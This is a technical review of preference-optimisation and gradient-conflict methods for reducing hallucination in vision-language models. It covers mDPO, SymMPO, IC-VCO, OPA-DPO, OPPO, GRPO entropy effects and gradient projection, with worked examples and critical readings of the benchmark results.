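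The third row replaces the length-based target with $\beta$. If $\beta$ is the usual 0.1, the chosen reward soon exceeds the target, the formula gives a negative number and the clamp holds the coefficient at 0.3. In that case the row tests a constant coefficient of 0.3, which still recovered about 70 per cent of ACPO's advantage over DPO on POPE. A fair test of the adaptive target would compare it with several constants between 0.3 and 0.95, with more than one training run for each.

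The developers also used Google's Gemini to compare answers from ACPO and the baselines, swapping the order to avoid position bias. Gemini rated ACPO's answers above every baseline's. However, the ratings depended partly on similarity to the human-annotated chosen answers, which ACPO is designed to keep probable, so this test favours ACPO.

The preference data are private, so outsiders cannot reproduce these results or check how long the answers were, how much the chosen and rejected answers overlapped, or whether the pairs were mainly about visual errors. ACPO's developers acknowledge that it still needs testing on public data. Until then, a developer who sees DPO lower a model's hallucination scores could first try DPO-Shift with a few constant coefficients, which adds one multiplication to the loss.

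## Making preference training depend on the image

DPO can widen the margin between two answers without using the image. If the better answers in a set of preference pairs tend to mention fewer objects and hedge more than the worse ones, a model can separate most pairs by favouring short, cautious answers, whatever the image shows. Caution also lowers many hallucination scores, which can hide the problem.

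A control experiment can show whether preference training depends on the image. Researchers train a second model on the same pairs with the images removed, then test both models on ordinary questions with images. If the two score alike, the images added little to what preference training taught. *mDPO* (2024) reports this result for Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, trained on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset. Pairing each question with a mismatched image would be a stricter control, because the input keeps its usual format.

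Log-probabilities provide similar evidence. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher the normalised log-probability was for accurate answers than for hallucinated ones. DPO increased this difference by 0.44 when the model had the image and by 0.53 when it had only the text. Most of what the model learned from DPO therefore did not depend on the image.

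### The image comparison and the anchor

mDPO adds two terms to DPO. One compares the same answer under the real image $I$ and a damaged copy $I'$, originally a random crop. The other, the anchor, acts on the chosen answer alone. With $x$ now standing for the prompt only, let

$$r(I, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I, x)}.$$

The full loss is

$$L_{\text{mDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - r(I,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - r(I',y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - \delta\big).$$

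The anchor $\delta$ is usually 0, so the last term pushes the chosen answer's reward above zero. This counters likelihood displacement but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities under the real image, and $g'_w$ for the chosen answer's gradient under the damaged one. At the start of training every reward is zero and every logistic factor is 0.5, so

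$$\nabla L_{\text{mDPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(g_w - g_l) + (g_w - g'_w) + g_w\Big].$$

A two-parameter example separates the effects. The model chooses between "green" and "yellow" for a banana, and the log-odds of "green" are $a + bv$. Here $a$ is the language prior, $b$ is the influence of the image, and $v$ is 1 for the real picture of a green banana and 0 for the damaged copy. With $a = b = 0$, the three brackets push the parameters as follows:

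| Part of the loss | Push on the prior $a$ | Push on image influence $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing images | 0 | 0.5 |
| Anchor | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing answers makes "green" more likely for every banana, not just this one. Over a balanced set of green and yellow bananas, the updates to $a$ would cancel, but a habit such as hedging goes with the better answer in most pairs, so its updates do not cancel. Comparing images changes only $b$ at first, but also starts to lower $a$ once $b$ is positive.

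However, a model can satisfy the image term equally well by making the answer more likely under the real image or less likely under the damaged one. As a shortcut, it could learn to recognise cropped pictures and lower the probability of everything it might say about them.

mDPO also changes the balance between the two answers. Adding up the brackets gives $3g_w - g_l - g'_w$, so the chosen answer under the real image has three times the weight of the rejected one. DPO-Shift showed that rebalancing alone can help. Comparing mDPO with plain DPO therefore mixes two effects, and the cleaner test removes only the image term.

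On LLaVA-1.5-7B with 10,000 preference pairs, mDPO had lower Hal and CHAIR scores than DPO on AMBER (24.5 against 34.5 for Hal, and 4.4 against 6.5 for CHAIR). In the ablation on Bunny-3B, removing either the image term or the anchor increased hallucination, and removing the image term increased it more.

### Normalising terms that do not cancel

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object that the image term does not follow from DPO's own derivation. DPO can leave out the term $\beta \log Z$ because it is the same for two answers to one image. With that term restored, the full reward is

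$$R(I,y) = r(I,y) + \beta \log Z(I,x), \qquad Z(I,x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\, e^{R(I,y)/\beta}.$$

Subtracting the rewards of one answer under two images does not remove $Z$:

$$R(I,y_w) - R(I',y_w) = u + c, \qquad c = \beta \log \frac{Z(I,x)}{Z(I',x)},$$

where $u = r(I,y_w) - r(I',y_w)$ is the only part that mDPO keeps. If the underlying reward is fixed, $c$ does not depend on the parameters in training, and the gradients are

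$$\text{derived loss: } -\sigma(-(u+c))\,\nabla u, \qquad \text{mDPO: } -\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u.$$

For a given pair, the gradients of the mDPO loss and the derived loss point in the same direction and differ only in size. At $u = 0$, the logistic factor is 0.5 in mDPO, whereas in the derived loss it would be 0.12 if $c = 2$ and 0.88 if $c = -2$. Leaving out $c$ therefore gives some images too much influence on training and others too little.

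How serious this is depends on what the reward means. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one image changes no preference between those answers, so the data cannot determine how rewards compare across images. One permitted choice is $R = r$. Then $Z$ is the sum of $\pi(y \mid I,x)$ over all answers, which is 1, so $c$ vanishes. mDPO's image term therefore does not follow from preferences between answers, but it can still be a sensible regularisation term.

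Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, tried to measure how much the normalising terms hurt performance in practice. They replaced DPO's comparison of answers with a comparison of images, and the average score over five benchmarks fell by 1.97 points on one dataset and 0.56 on another. But this change also removed the only direct training signal about which answer was better, so the fall cannot be attributed to the normalising terms.

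### SymMPO: a second image with its own answer

Liu and colleagues' remedy, SymMPO, gives the second image a correct answer of its own. If $I$ shows a green banana and $I'$ a yellow one, the answers $y$ and $y'$ trade places:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(I,y) - r(I,y')\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(I',y') - r(I',y)\big).$$

Each comparison stays within one image, so $Z$ cancels. In the banana example, $v = 1$ for the green picture and $v = -1$ for the yellow one. The pushes on $(a, b)$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, which add up to $(0, 2)$. A preference based on wording gains nothing, because it helps with one picture as much as it hurts with the other.

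A further term penalises the squared difference between the two margins. Liu and colleagues justify it by saying that similar images should produce similar margins, but it can be read more directly as a penalty on the part of the preference that does not depend on the image. Let $d(I)$ be the model's added preference for $y$ over $y'$ under image $I$. The two margins are $d(I)$ and $-d(I')$, so their difference is $d(I) + d(I')$, which is twice the average preference for $y$ over $y'$ across the two images. SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and applies an anchor to both correct answers.

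Liu and colleagues compared the three methods by training LLaVA-1.5 with each on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs. Each cell gives the 7B result, then the 13B result.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | AMBER yes/no accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 / 51.2 | 56.2 / 59.4 | 71.8 / 71.3 |
| DPO | 12.9 / 15.4 | 49.0 / 45.8 | 71.3 / 69.2 |
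| mDPO | 19.9 / 20.9 | 50.0 / 43.8 | 80.6 / 83.8 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 / 20.4 | 42.7 / 39.6 | 82.6 / 84.9 |

On AMBER's questions, mDPO accounts for most of the improvement over DPO, and SymMPO adds only one or two points. On Object HalBench's image descriptions, plain DPO beat both. Liu and colleagues suspect their training data, because it was built from automatic captions that miss fine details. That might explain weak results in general, but DPO learned from the same chosen and rejected answers and did better.

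Removing the pair loss from the 7B model lowered AMBER accuracy from 82.6 to 81.7 per cent and raised the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 42.7 to 50.0 per cent, a difference of seven questions out of 96. The model improved slightly on Object HalBench, from 19.5 to 18.1. Removing the anchor hurt more, lowering AMBER accuracy to 79.5 per cent and raising the MMHal-Bench rate to 59.4 per cent.

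### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

Deng and colleagues answer the objection differently. Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimisation (IC-VCO), shows the model both images at once and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The order of the images is random. With $M$ for the pair of images and $\hat x$ for the extended prompt, the main term is

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(M,\hat x,y) - r(M,\hat x,y')\big).$$

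Both answers share the same images and prompt, so $Z$ cancels again. A mirrored term asks about the other image and reverses the preference.

Users normally supply one image, so IC-VCO also trains on single images, with an anchor in both the two-image and single-image settings. A distillation term trains the single-image ranking to match the two-image ranking. Let $p_{\text{multi}}$ and $p_{\text{single}}$ be the probabilities of the correct ranking in the two settings, each computed as $\sigma$ of the margin. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to the single-image margin is $p_{\text{single}} - p_{\text{multi}}$. If $p_{\text{single}}$ is 0.7 and $p_{\text{multi}}$ is 0.9, the derivative is $-0.2$, so gradient descent increases the single-image margin. The derivative is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The term is active only when the two-image ranking is correct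 and more confident than the single-image one.

Deng and colleagues made each second image by using an image editor to change only one detail, then rewrote the correct answer to match. They compared the resulting 19,453 examples with SymMPO's 21,400 synthetic examples, whose second images came from a text-to-image model. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks, and every method started from a model fine-tuned on the correct answers.

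| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, synthetic | Same model, edited | LLaVA-OneVision-7B, synthetic | Same model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO, without its DPO term | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

The original models scored 59.14 and 62.46. mDPO and the reduced SymMPO differ by at most 0.2 points, and each scores higher twice. If the uncancelled terms did serious harm, SymMPO should have had a more consistent advantage, although the missing DPO term may have lowered its scores.

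IC-VCO has the best average in every column, but much of its lead on the first model comes from outside the hallucination tests. With edited images it beat SymMPO by 1.24 points, and about 0.85 points of that came from BLINK, a test of general visual perception. On AMBER's questions about relations it scored 70.47, below the original model's 74.51. Deng and colleagues note that only 828 of their edits changed a relation. On LLaVA-OneVision, its overall accuracy on HallusionBench was 62.54 per cent with edited images, below mDPO's 63.90.

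IC-VCO's ablations on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave do not include the most useful test, which would remove only the two-image comparison. Removing the distillation term lowered the average from 63.35 to 63.04, and removing the single-image training lowered it to 62.69. Removing the anchors, which keep correct answers probable, lowered it to 61.15, only 0.75 points above DPO on the same data, so most of IC-VCO's advantage over DPO depended on them.

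### OPA-DPO: making corrected answers likely first

A corrected answer may be one the model would almost never write. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) call such answers off-policy and argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO can hardly teach them. Suppose training raises an answer's log-probability from −100 to −70. With $\beta = 0.1$, its reward is now 3, and if the rejected answer has not moved, the logistic factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05. The pair has nearly stopped contributing to the gradient, but the model still has almost no chance of producing the answer.

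Their method, OPA-DPO, deals with this before preference training starts:

1. The model answers questions about a set of images.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence for hallucination and corrects the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers and on reference answers makes both more likely.
4. Preference training starts from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

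The preference loss has the same three parts as mDPO, with a weight of 0.2 on the image term and 1 on the anchor. The damaged image has 30 per cent of its pixels masked. Sentences that GPT-4V marked as misreading the image count for more in the image term. Yang and colleagues used 4,800 examples, with these results on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Version | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Descriptions stuck repeating text (%) |
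|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.7 | 51.6 | 34.7 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.6 | 52.8 | 23.2 | Not reported |
| Preference training only | 3.8 | 48.0 | 22.6 | Not reported |
| Full OPA-DPO | 2.2 | 47.9 | 11.6 | 0.6 |
| Full, without the image term | 5.1 | 50.7 | 15.4 | 15.7 |
| Full, without the anchor | 2.3 | 45.6 | 13.2 | 6.7 |

Fine-tuning and preference training each removed about a third of the hallucinated descriptions, and together they removed two thirds. The image term had a smaller effect, lowering the Hal score from 15.4 to 11.6. It also reduced the number of real objects mentioned. The 13B model showed the same trade-off, with the image term lowering Hal from 16.9 to 12.8 and Cover from 53.1 to 48.3.

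Without the image term, nearly one description in six repeated a phrase or sentence and never ended. This is unexpected, and the paper does not explain why an image comparison should prevent it. The repeated text may account for some of the rise in CHAIR, which more than doubled while Hal rose by a third.

On adversarial POPE, the 7B model's precision rose from 89.1 to 95.6 per cent, but its accuracy fell from 84.9 to 82.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model answers "yes" less often and has become somewhat conservative.

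### OPPO: ordering images by strength of evidence

The methods so far compare a real image with a worse or different one, but Zou and colleagues also compare it with a better one. They noticed that models often attend to the right part of a picture and still answer wrongly. When they used LLaVA-1.5's own attention to magnify that part before the model answered, its accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, rose from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent.

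Their training method, OPPO, builds this into the loss. For each image $I$ it makes a stronger view $I^+$, by stretching the regions that the model attends to, and a weaker view $I^-$, by adding heavy noise. The correct answer should become more likely as the evidence improves:

$$L_{\text{evidence}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(I^+,y_w) - r(I,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - r(I^-,y_w)\big).$$

The original image appears once with each sign. If both comparisons use the same $\beta$, as in the paper's best-scoring setting, the gradient at the start of training is

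$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big[(g^+ - g) + (g - g^-)\big] = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g^+ - g^-),$$

where $g^+$, $g$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the answer's log-probability under the three views. The answer under the original image, which is the kind of image the model will see in use, gets no direct push at all. Later the smaller of the two gaps has the larger logistic factor. The stretched picture resembles the original more than the noisy one does, so that gap probably stays smaller, and the net push on the answer under the original image is then downwards. OPPO has no anchor to resist this. It relies on the ordinary DPO loss and on extra terms for the key words and for drift from the reference model.

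Zou and colleagues trained three models on 8,000 examples. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B the gains were modest: AMBER's Hal score was 21.1 originally, 20.5 after DPO, 20.8 after mDPO and 19.2 after OPPO. The mDPO scores they list for LLaVA-1.5 largely repeat those published with mDPO, which used different data, so they do not give a matched comparison. The ablation used LLaVA-NeXT-8B:

| Version | POPE accuracy (%) | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER CHAIR |
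|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.5 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| Full OPPO | 87.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Without the evidence term | 86.5 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Stretching the wrong regions | 86.4 | 7.5 | Not reported |

The evidence term made a large difference on Object HalBench and a small one on AMBER, but the AMBER difference is hard to trust. Removing either word-level term alone gave a CHAIR score above 5, while removing both gave 4.2, so scores may vary by about a point between training runs.

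For the last row, Zou and colleagues shifted the attention maps at random. POPE accuracy was then no better than without the evidence term, which is good evidence that magnifying the relevant region matters.

All the preference methods Zou and colleagues tested lowered the model's score on KIE-HVQA, which asks about text in documents. The original model scored 43.5 per cent, compared with 29.0 after DPO, 27.8 after mDPO and 31.6 after OPPO. They suggest that training weakened the models' ability to follow the benchmark's long instructions. Whatever the cause, a developer whose users upload invoices should test for this drop before adopting any of these methods.

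### Choosing the comparison image

When the second image is obviously damaged, the model can easily get the comparison right for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues tested SymMPO and mDPO with five kinds of second image: a similar photograph, a noisy copy, a synthetic picture, a crop and a black image. The first three worked better than crops and black images. SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind except black images, where it had to learn a "correct" answer about an image with no content.

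Edited images should be harder still, because only the detail in question differs. Deng and colleagues' edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to the originals, compared with 72.9 for synthetic images. Every method in their comparison scored higher with the edited data, by 0.08 to 1.23 points. But the edited data also included closely matched answers, and markers for the changed words that focused the single-image loss on them. Plain DPO, which never compares two images, gained 1.11 points on LLaVA-OneVision, so the better-matched answers and markers may explain much of the improvement.

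To check for the shortcut, a developer can make two altered copies of each held-out photograph of a green banana, one with the banana recoloured yellow and one with the background cropped but the banana intact. After training, the probability of "green" should fall sharply for the recoloured copy and hardly at all for the cropped one. If it falls sharply for both, the model has learned to detect altered pictures.

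## Reducing conflict between training gradients

All training examples update the same parameters, so a step that corrects the answer about one picture also changes the answers about others. Training a model to mention the fork in one photograph of a dinner table may make it more likely to mention forks in dinner photographs that have none. Several methods use gradients to measure these side effects and try to limit the harmful ones.

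### How one update changes another answer

Suppose a model takes one training step on example $u$ with learning rate $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta\nabla L_u$, so to first order the loss on another example $o$ changes by

$$\Delta L_o \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_o \cdot \nabla L_u.$$

The step also improves the model on $o$ if the inner product is positive (the gradients are aligned), and makes it worse if the inner product is negative (the gradients conflict).

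In a toy model, the log-odds of answering "yes" to "Is there a fork?" are $z = ax_1 + bx_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the picture shows a plate and $x_2$ is 1 if it shows a fork. Both $a$ and $b$ start at zero, so the probability of "yes" is 0.5. The training picture shows a plate and a fork, and the loss gradient is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.4$, one step moves both parameters to 0.2.

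| Other picture | Right answer | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork in a drawer, no plate | Yes | (0, −0.5) | 0.25 | −0.100 | −0.095 |
| Plate on a bare tablecloth | No | (0.5, 0) | −0.25 | +0.100 | +0.105 |

The step strengthened a correct link, from a visible fork to "yes", and a false one, from a plate to "yes".

The inner product has three factors:

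$$\nabla L_o \cdot \nabla L_u = (p_o - y_o)\,K(o,u)\,(p_u - y_u), \qquad K(o,u) = \nabla_\theta z_o \cdot \nabla_\theta z_u.$$

The outer factors are the model's errors on the two examples. The middle factor is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much changing the logits for $u$ also changes the logits for $o$. With a full vocabulary, the kernel is a matrix, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the analysis to whole answers from vision-language models.

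In the toy model, the kernel is 1 for both pictures. A large kernel therefore means strong influence, and the errors determine whether that influence helps or harms. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same point about image generators and adds that the kernel is impractical to control in large models.

### How GRPO changes word probabilities

GRPO has the model sample several answers to each question and gives each answer a reward $r_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage compares each reward with the rest of the group:

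$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of four answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong answer gets $-1$. If one of eight is right, it gets $+2.65$ and each wrong answer gets $-0.38$. If all the answers get the same reward, the question provides no training signal.

For each sampled token $y_t$, training increases $\rho_t A$, where $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. GRPO also limits how far this ratio can move and usually adds a KL penalty. Leaving those aside, the loss is $-\rho_t A$, and its gradient on the logit of word $v$ is

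$$\frac{\partial(-\rho_t A)}{\partial z_v} = A\,\rho_t\,(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]).$$

The ratio is 1 at the first step, so the gradient is the next-token gradient multiplied by the advantage. A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse.

*Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan et al., 2026) concludes that positive advantages sharpen the distribution and negative ones flatten it. This holds when the model already favours the sampled word. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) explains that the effect is the opposite for an unlikely word. The table below shows the effect of one full step on the logits of a model that initially gives "fork" a probability of 0.7, "spoon" 0.2 and "bowl" 0.1. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, starts at 0.80.

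| Sampled word | Advantage | Fork | Spoon | Bowl | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | +1 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Fork | −1 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Bowl | +1 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| Bowl | −1 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.52 |

*STARE* (2026) also finds that whether entropy rises or falls depends on both the advantage and the sampled word's probability. Averaged over many samples, entropy falls if the high-reward answers are mostly ones to which the model already assigns high probability.

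The last row describes a risk for hallucination. If the tablecloth is bare, both "bowl" and "fork" are wrong, but penalising "bowl" makes "fork" more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which a negative gradient on an unlikely word concentrates probability on words that were already likely.

### Regulating gradient similarity in Ground What You See

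Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and made three changes to GRPO. The first is a caption reward. The model writes a plan and a caption before it reasons and answers, and it receives the reward if a separate language model answers the question correctly from the caption alone.

The second change was to sample 64 answers to each training question and keep the half of the questions whose rewards varied most. The researchers argue that easy questions make the model overconfident. The entropy analysis supports this, because the right answers to an easy question are already likely, so rewarding them and penalising the rare wrong ones both tend to sharpen the distribution. The researchers' own explanation, that easy questions mainly produce positive advantages, is weaker because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group, however easy the question.

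The third change is a regularisation term on the similarity between the gradients of different examples.

#### The last-layer approximation

Computing the full kernel for a model of this size is impractical. Pan and colleagues instead represent each example by $f_i$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final layer, and compare examples by cosine similarity. Suppose the final layer is a matrix that turns a hidden state $h$ into logits. For an answer of one token,

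$$f_i = (e_{y_i} - p_i)\,h_i^{\top},$$

where $e_{y_i}$ is a vector with 1 for the answer's word and 0 elsewhere. The cosine then splits into two factors:

$$\cos(f_i, f_j) = \cos(e_{y_i} - p_i,\; e_{y_j} - p_j)\,\cos(h_i, h_j).$$

Unlike the kernel, this measure includes the errors. But it leaves out the advantages, so it doesn't capture that two answers with nearly identical gradients will conflict in training if one has a positive advantage and the other a negative one.

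The approximation also ignores every earlier layer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) notes that a network follows a different kernel when only its last layer is trained. The single-word experiments of Razin and colleagues show how far a last-layer analysis can mislead.

#### The threshold and the contrastive term

For each example in a batch, the method sorts the others by similarity. Those below 0.54 are positives, which the loss pulls closer, and those above are negatives, which it pushes away. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of $f_i$ and $f_j$, and $P_i$ for the positives of example $i$. The loss for that example is

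$$\ell_i = \log \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}} - \log \sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}},$$

and the regularisation term is the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch.

Suppose an example has similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8 to three others. Its loss is 0.78, and the derivatives with respect to the three similarities are $+0.54$, $-0.42$ and $-0.12$. Training lowers the first similarity and raises the other two, but it acts much more strongly on the pair just below the threshold (0.5) than on the pair that conflicts (−0.8).

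If no similarity exceeds 0.54, the two sums are equal and the loss is zero. The term therefore has no effect in a batch where most gradients are close to perpendicular. If every similarity exceeds 0.54, the sum over positives is empty and the loss is infinite, so the software has to skip that example.

The paper's stated aim is to keep similarities in a middle range, which requires sorting the pairs again as their similarities change during training. With fixed groups, the loss keeps falling as the positives approach a similarity of 1 and the negatives approach −1. The paper's plots of final-layer representations for 129 examples, including the anchor, look more like the result of fixed groups. After training, the examples that began with low gradient similarity to the anchor had formed a tight cluster around it, and those that began with high similarity had moved away.

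#### Why pull dissimilar gradients together?

Pan and colleagues argue that if similarity is too low, examples that could help each other have too little influence on each other. But a similarity near zero usually means that training on one example has little effect on the other, which is what a developer would want for a question about a fork and a question about the axis of a chart. The sorting ignores what the examples mean, and they point out that NTK similarity is quite different from similarity in meaning.

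In the toy model, the training picture has a similarity of 0.71 to the fork in the drawer and −0.71 to the bare tablecloth. The term would push the helpful pair apart and pull the conflicting pair together. Contrastive losses on image and text vectors avoid this problem because their pairs are chosen by meaning.

The term might still help with yes/no questions. The errors for opposite answers have a cosine of −1, so the similarity of the gradients is $-\cos(h_i,h_j)$. Raising this similarity makes the two hidden states less alike, which could help the model distinguish a plate with a fork from a plate without one. However, the term also separates similar examples that share an answer. When the answers are different words from a large vocabulary, the cosine of the errors is often close to zero, so the term has almost no effect on the hidden states. The paper doesn't test whether the benefit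 depends on the type of answer.

#### Differentiating the term

Since $f_i$ is itself a gradient, minimising the term would normally require the gradient of a gradient. But the last-layer formula contains only $p_i$ and $h_i$, which the model computes anyway, so ordinary backpropagation through the cosine is enough. The factorised form also avoids storing $f_i$, a matrix with hundreds of millions of entries for a model of this size.

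The researchers may instead have used gradient similarity only to sort the pairs, then applied the contrastive loss to the hidden states. That would be a different method, but it would fit the plots of representations. A third possibility is that the code contains an error. If it treats $f_i$ as a constant, as PyTorch does by default with computed gradients, the term contributes nothing to training. The researchers don't report how they differentiated the term or what weight they gave it, so anyone reproducing the method should check both in the released code.

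#### How much the term contributed

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.5 | 82.2 |
| GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 |
| Full package | 50.8 | 88.7 |
| Package without the contrastive term | 48.3 | 86.8 |
| Package without the caption reward | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| Package without captions | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Package with all training questions | 49.4 | 87.5 |

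The full method beat GRPO by 8.5 points on VideoHallucer and 5.1 on POPE. Without the contrastive term, it beat GRPO by 6.0 and 3.2 points, so the term added 2.5 and 1.9. The captions and their reward together made a larger difference than the contrastive term on both tests.

Plain GRPO lowered both hallucination scores, meaning the model hallucinated more, while raising its score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, from 63.7 to 69.3. Conflict between examples may have contributed to the extra hallucination, but Pan and colleagues did not measure how much conflict occurred during GRPO or whether their regularisation term reduced it. They also report no repeated runs, and a difference of 2.5 points on VideoHallucer amounts to only about two dozen question pairs.

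The paper sets the threshold at 0.54 because accuracy peaked there, but does not say which questions were used to measure accuracy. If they came from the test benchmarks, the gain is probably overstated. A useful control would assign the positives and negatives at random. If that worked equally well, gradient similarity would not explain the improvement.

The amount of conflict may also not predict the benefit of addressing it. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the cosine between the gradients of a main loss and a regularisation term in eight image-classification experiments. The gradients conflicted in all eight, with cosines from −0.21 to −0.96, but the correlation between the cosine and the method's gain was only −0.05. Eight experiments are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

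### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Gradient projection changes the update directly, without adding a term to the loss. If two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ conflict, it removes the part of $g_1$ that points against $g_2$:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 \qquad \text{if } g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0.$$

The result is perpendicular to $g_2$, so to first order a small step along it leaves the second loss unchanged. Take the gradients from the earlier example of a conflicting regularisation term, $\nabla L = (1, 0)$ and $\nabla R = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is −0.6 and $\nabla R$ has length 1, so projecting $\nabla L$ gives

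$$(1, 0) + 0.6\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48).$$

The full update then adds the other gradient. These are the rates at which the two losses fall:

| Update | Combined gradient | Fall in $L$ | Fall in $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Project $\nabla L$, then add $\nabla R$ | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Project $\nabla R$, then add $\nabla L$ | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
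| Project both, then add | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Projecting only one gradient protects the other loss but hinders the reduction of its own. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is below about −0.62, the loss whose gradient was projected would even rise. Projecting both gradients looks better than simple addition here only because it takes a step 1.6 times as long in the same direction, which a higher learning rate would also achieve.

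#### BalGrad

*See-Saw Modality Balance* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses projection to stop classifiers from relying too heavily on either images or text. Its method, BalGrad, trains small layers on top of a frozen image encoder and a frozen text encoder. A KL term encourages the image-only and text-only predictions to agree, with more pressure on whichever is doing worse. When the gradient of the main classification loss conflicts with that of the KL term, BalGrad projects the main gradient to protect the balance between image and text, as in the second row of the table. Separate classification losses for each input help the model keep learning the main task.

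On a dataset of food photographs with text, the two gradients conflicted in 66 per cent of training steps without projection and 36 per cent with it. On a dataset of hateful memes, projection reduced conflicts from 78 to 32 per cent of steps.

The main test removed either the image or the text and compared the two drops in accuracy. On the food data, projection alone narrowed the gap from 50.5 to 43.9 points, and the full method to 39.5. With both inputs present, projection alone hardly changed accuracy (76.2 per cent, against 76.0), while the full method reached 80.3.

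None of this measures hallucination. A model that depends too much on text may well hallucinate, but a model describing a picture should not aim to rely equally on both inputs. If the prompt mentions a fork and the image shows none, the model should base its answer on the image.

#### Position-aware modulation

*Beyond Layers* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies models that both answer questions about images and generate images. These models generate each image as a sequence of visual tokens, row by row. Learning to generate images can interfere with learning to understand them because the two tasks share parameters.

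For a layer with weights $W$, inputs $h_t$ and outputs $o_t$, the gradient of the generation loss $L_g$ is a sum over tokens:

$$\frac{\partial L_g}{\partial W} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L_g}{\partial o_t}\,h_t^{\top}.$$

The researchers split this sum into 16 groups by position in the image and compared each group with the understanding gradient. On Show-o, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average cosine was −0.18 for the first quarter of the image and −0.02 for the last. Early tokens determine the layout of the picture, while late ones mostly add texture.

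Position-aware modulation (PAM) projects the generation gradient only in the six groups that conflict most. With $\hat u$ as the direction of the understanding gradient, scaled to length 1, the rule for group $b$ is

$$g_b' = g_b - \min(0,\; g_b \cdot \hat u)\,\hat u.$$

PAM never changes the understanding gradient, so it protects understanding, as in the third row of the table. The protection is approximate because $\hat u$ is a running average that PAM refreshes only every 2,000 steps of a 20,000-step run.

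Jiang and colleagues mainly measured general image understanding and image generation, but they also report POPE scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | Show-o | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks together | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| Partly separate parameters for each task | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| PAM | 86.6 | 88.3 |
| Projection at random positions | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| Understanding only | 87.6 | Not reported |

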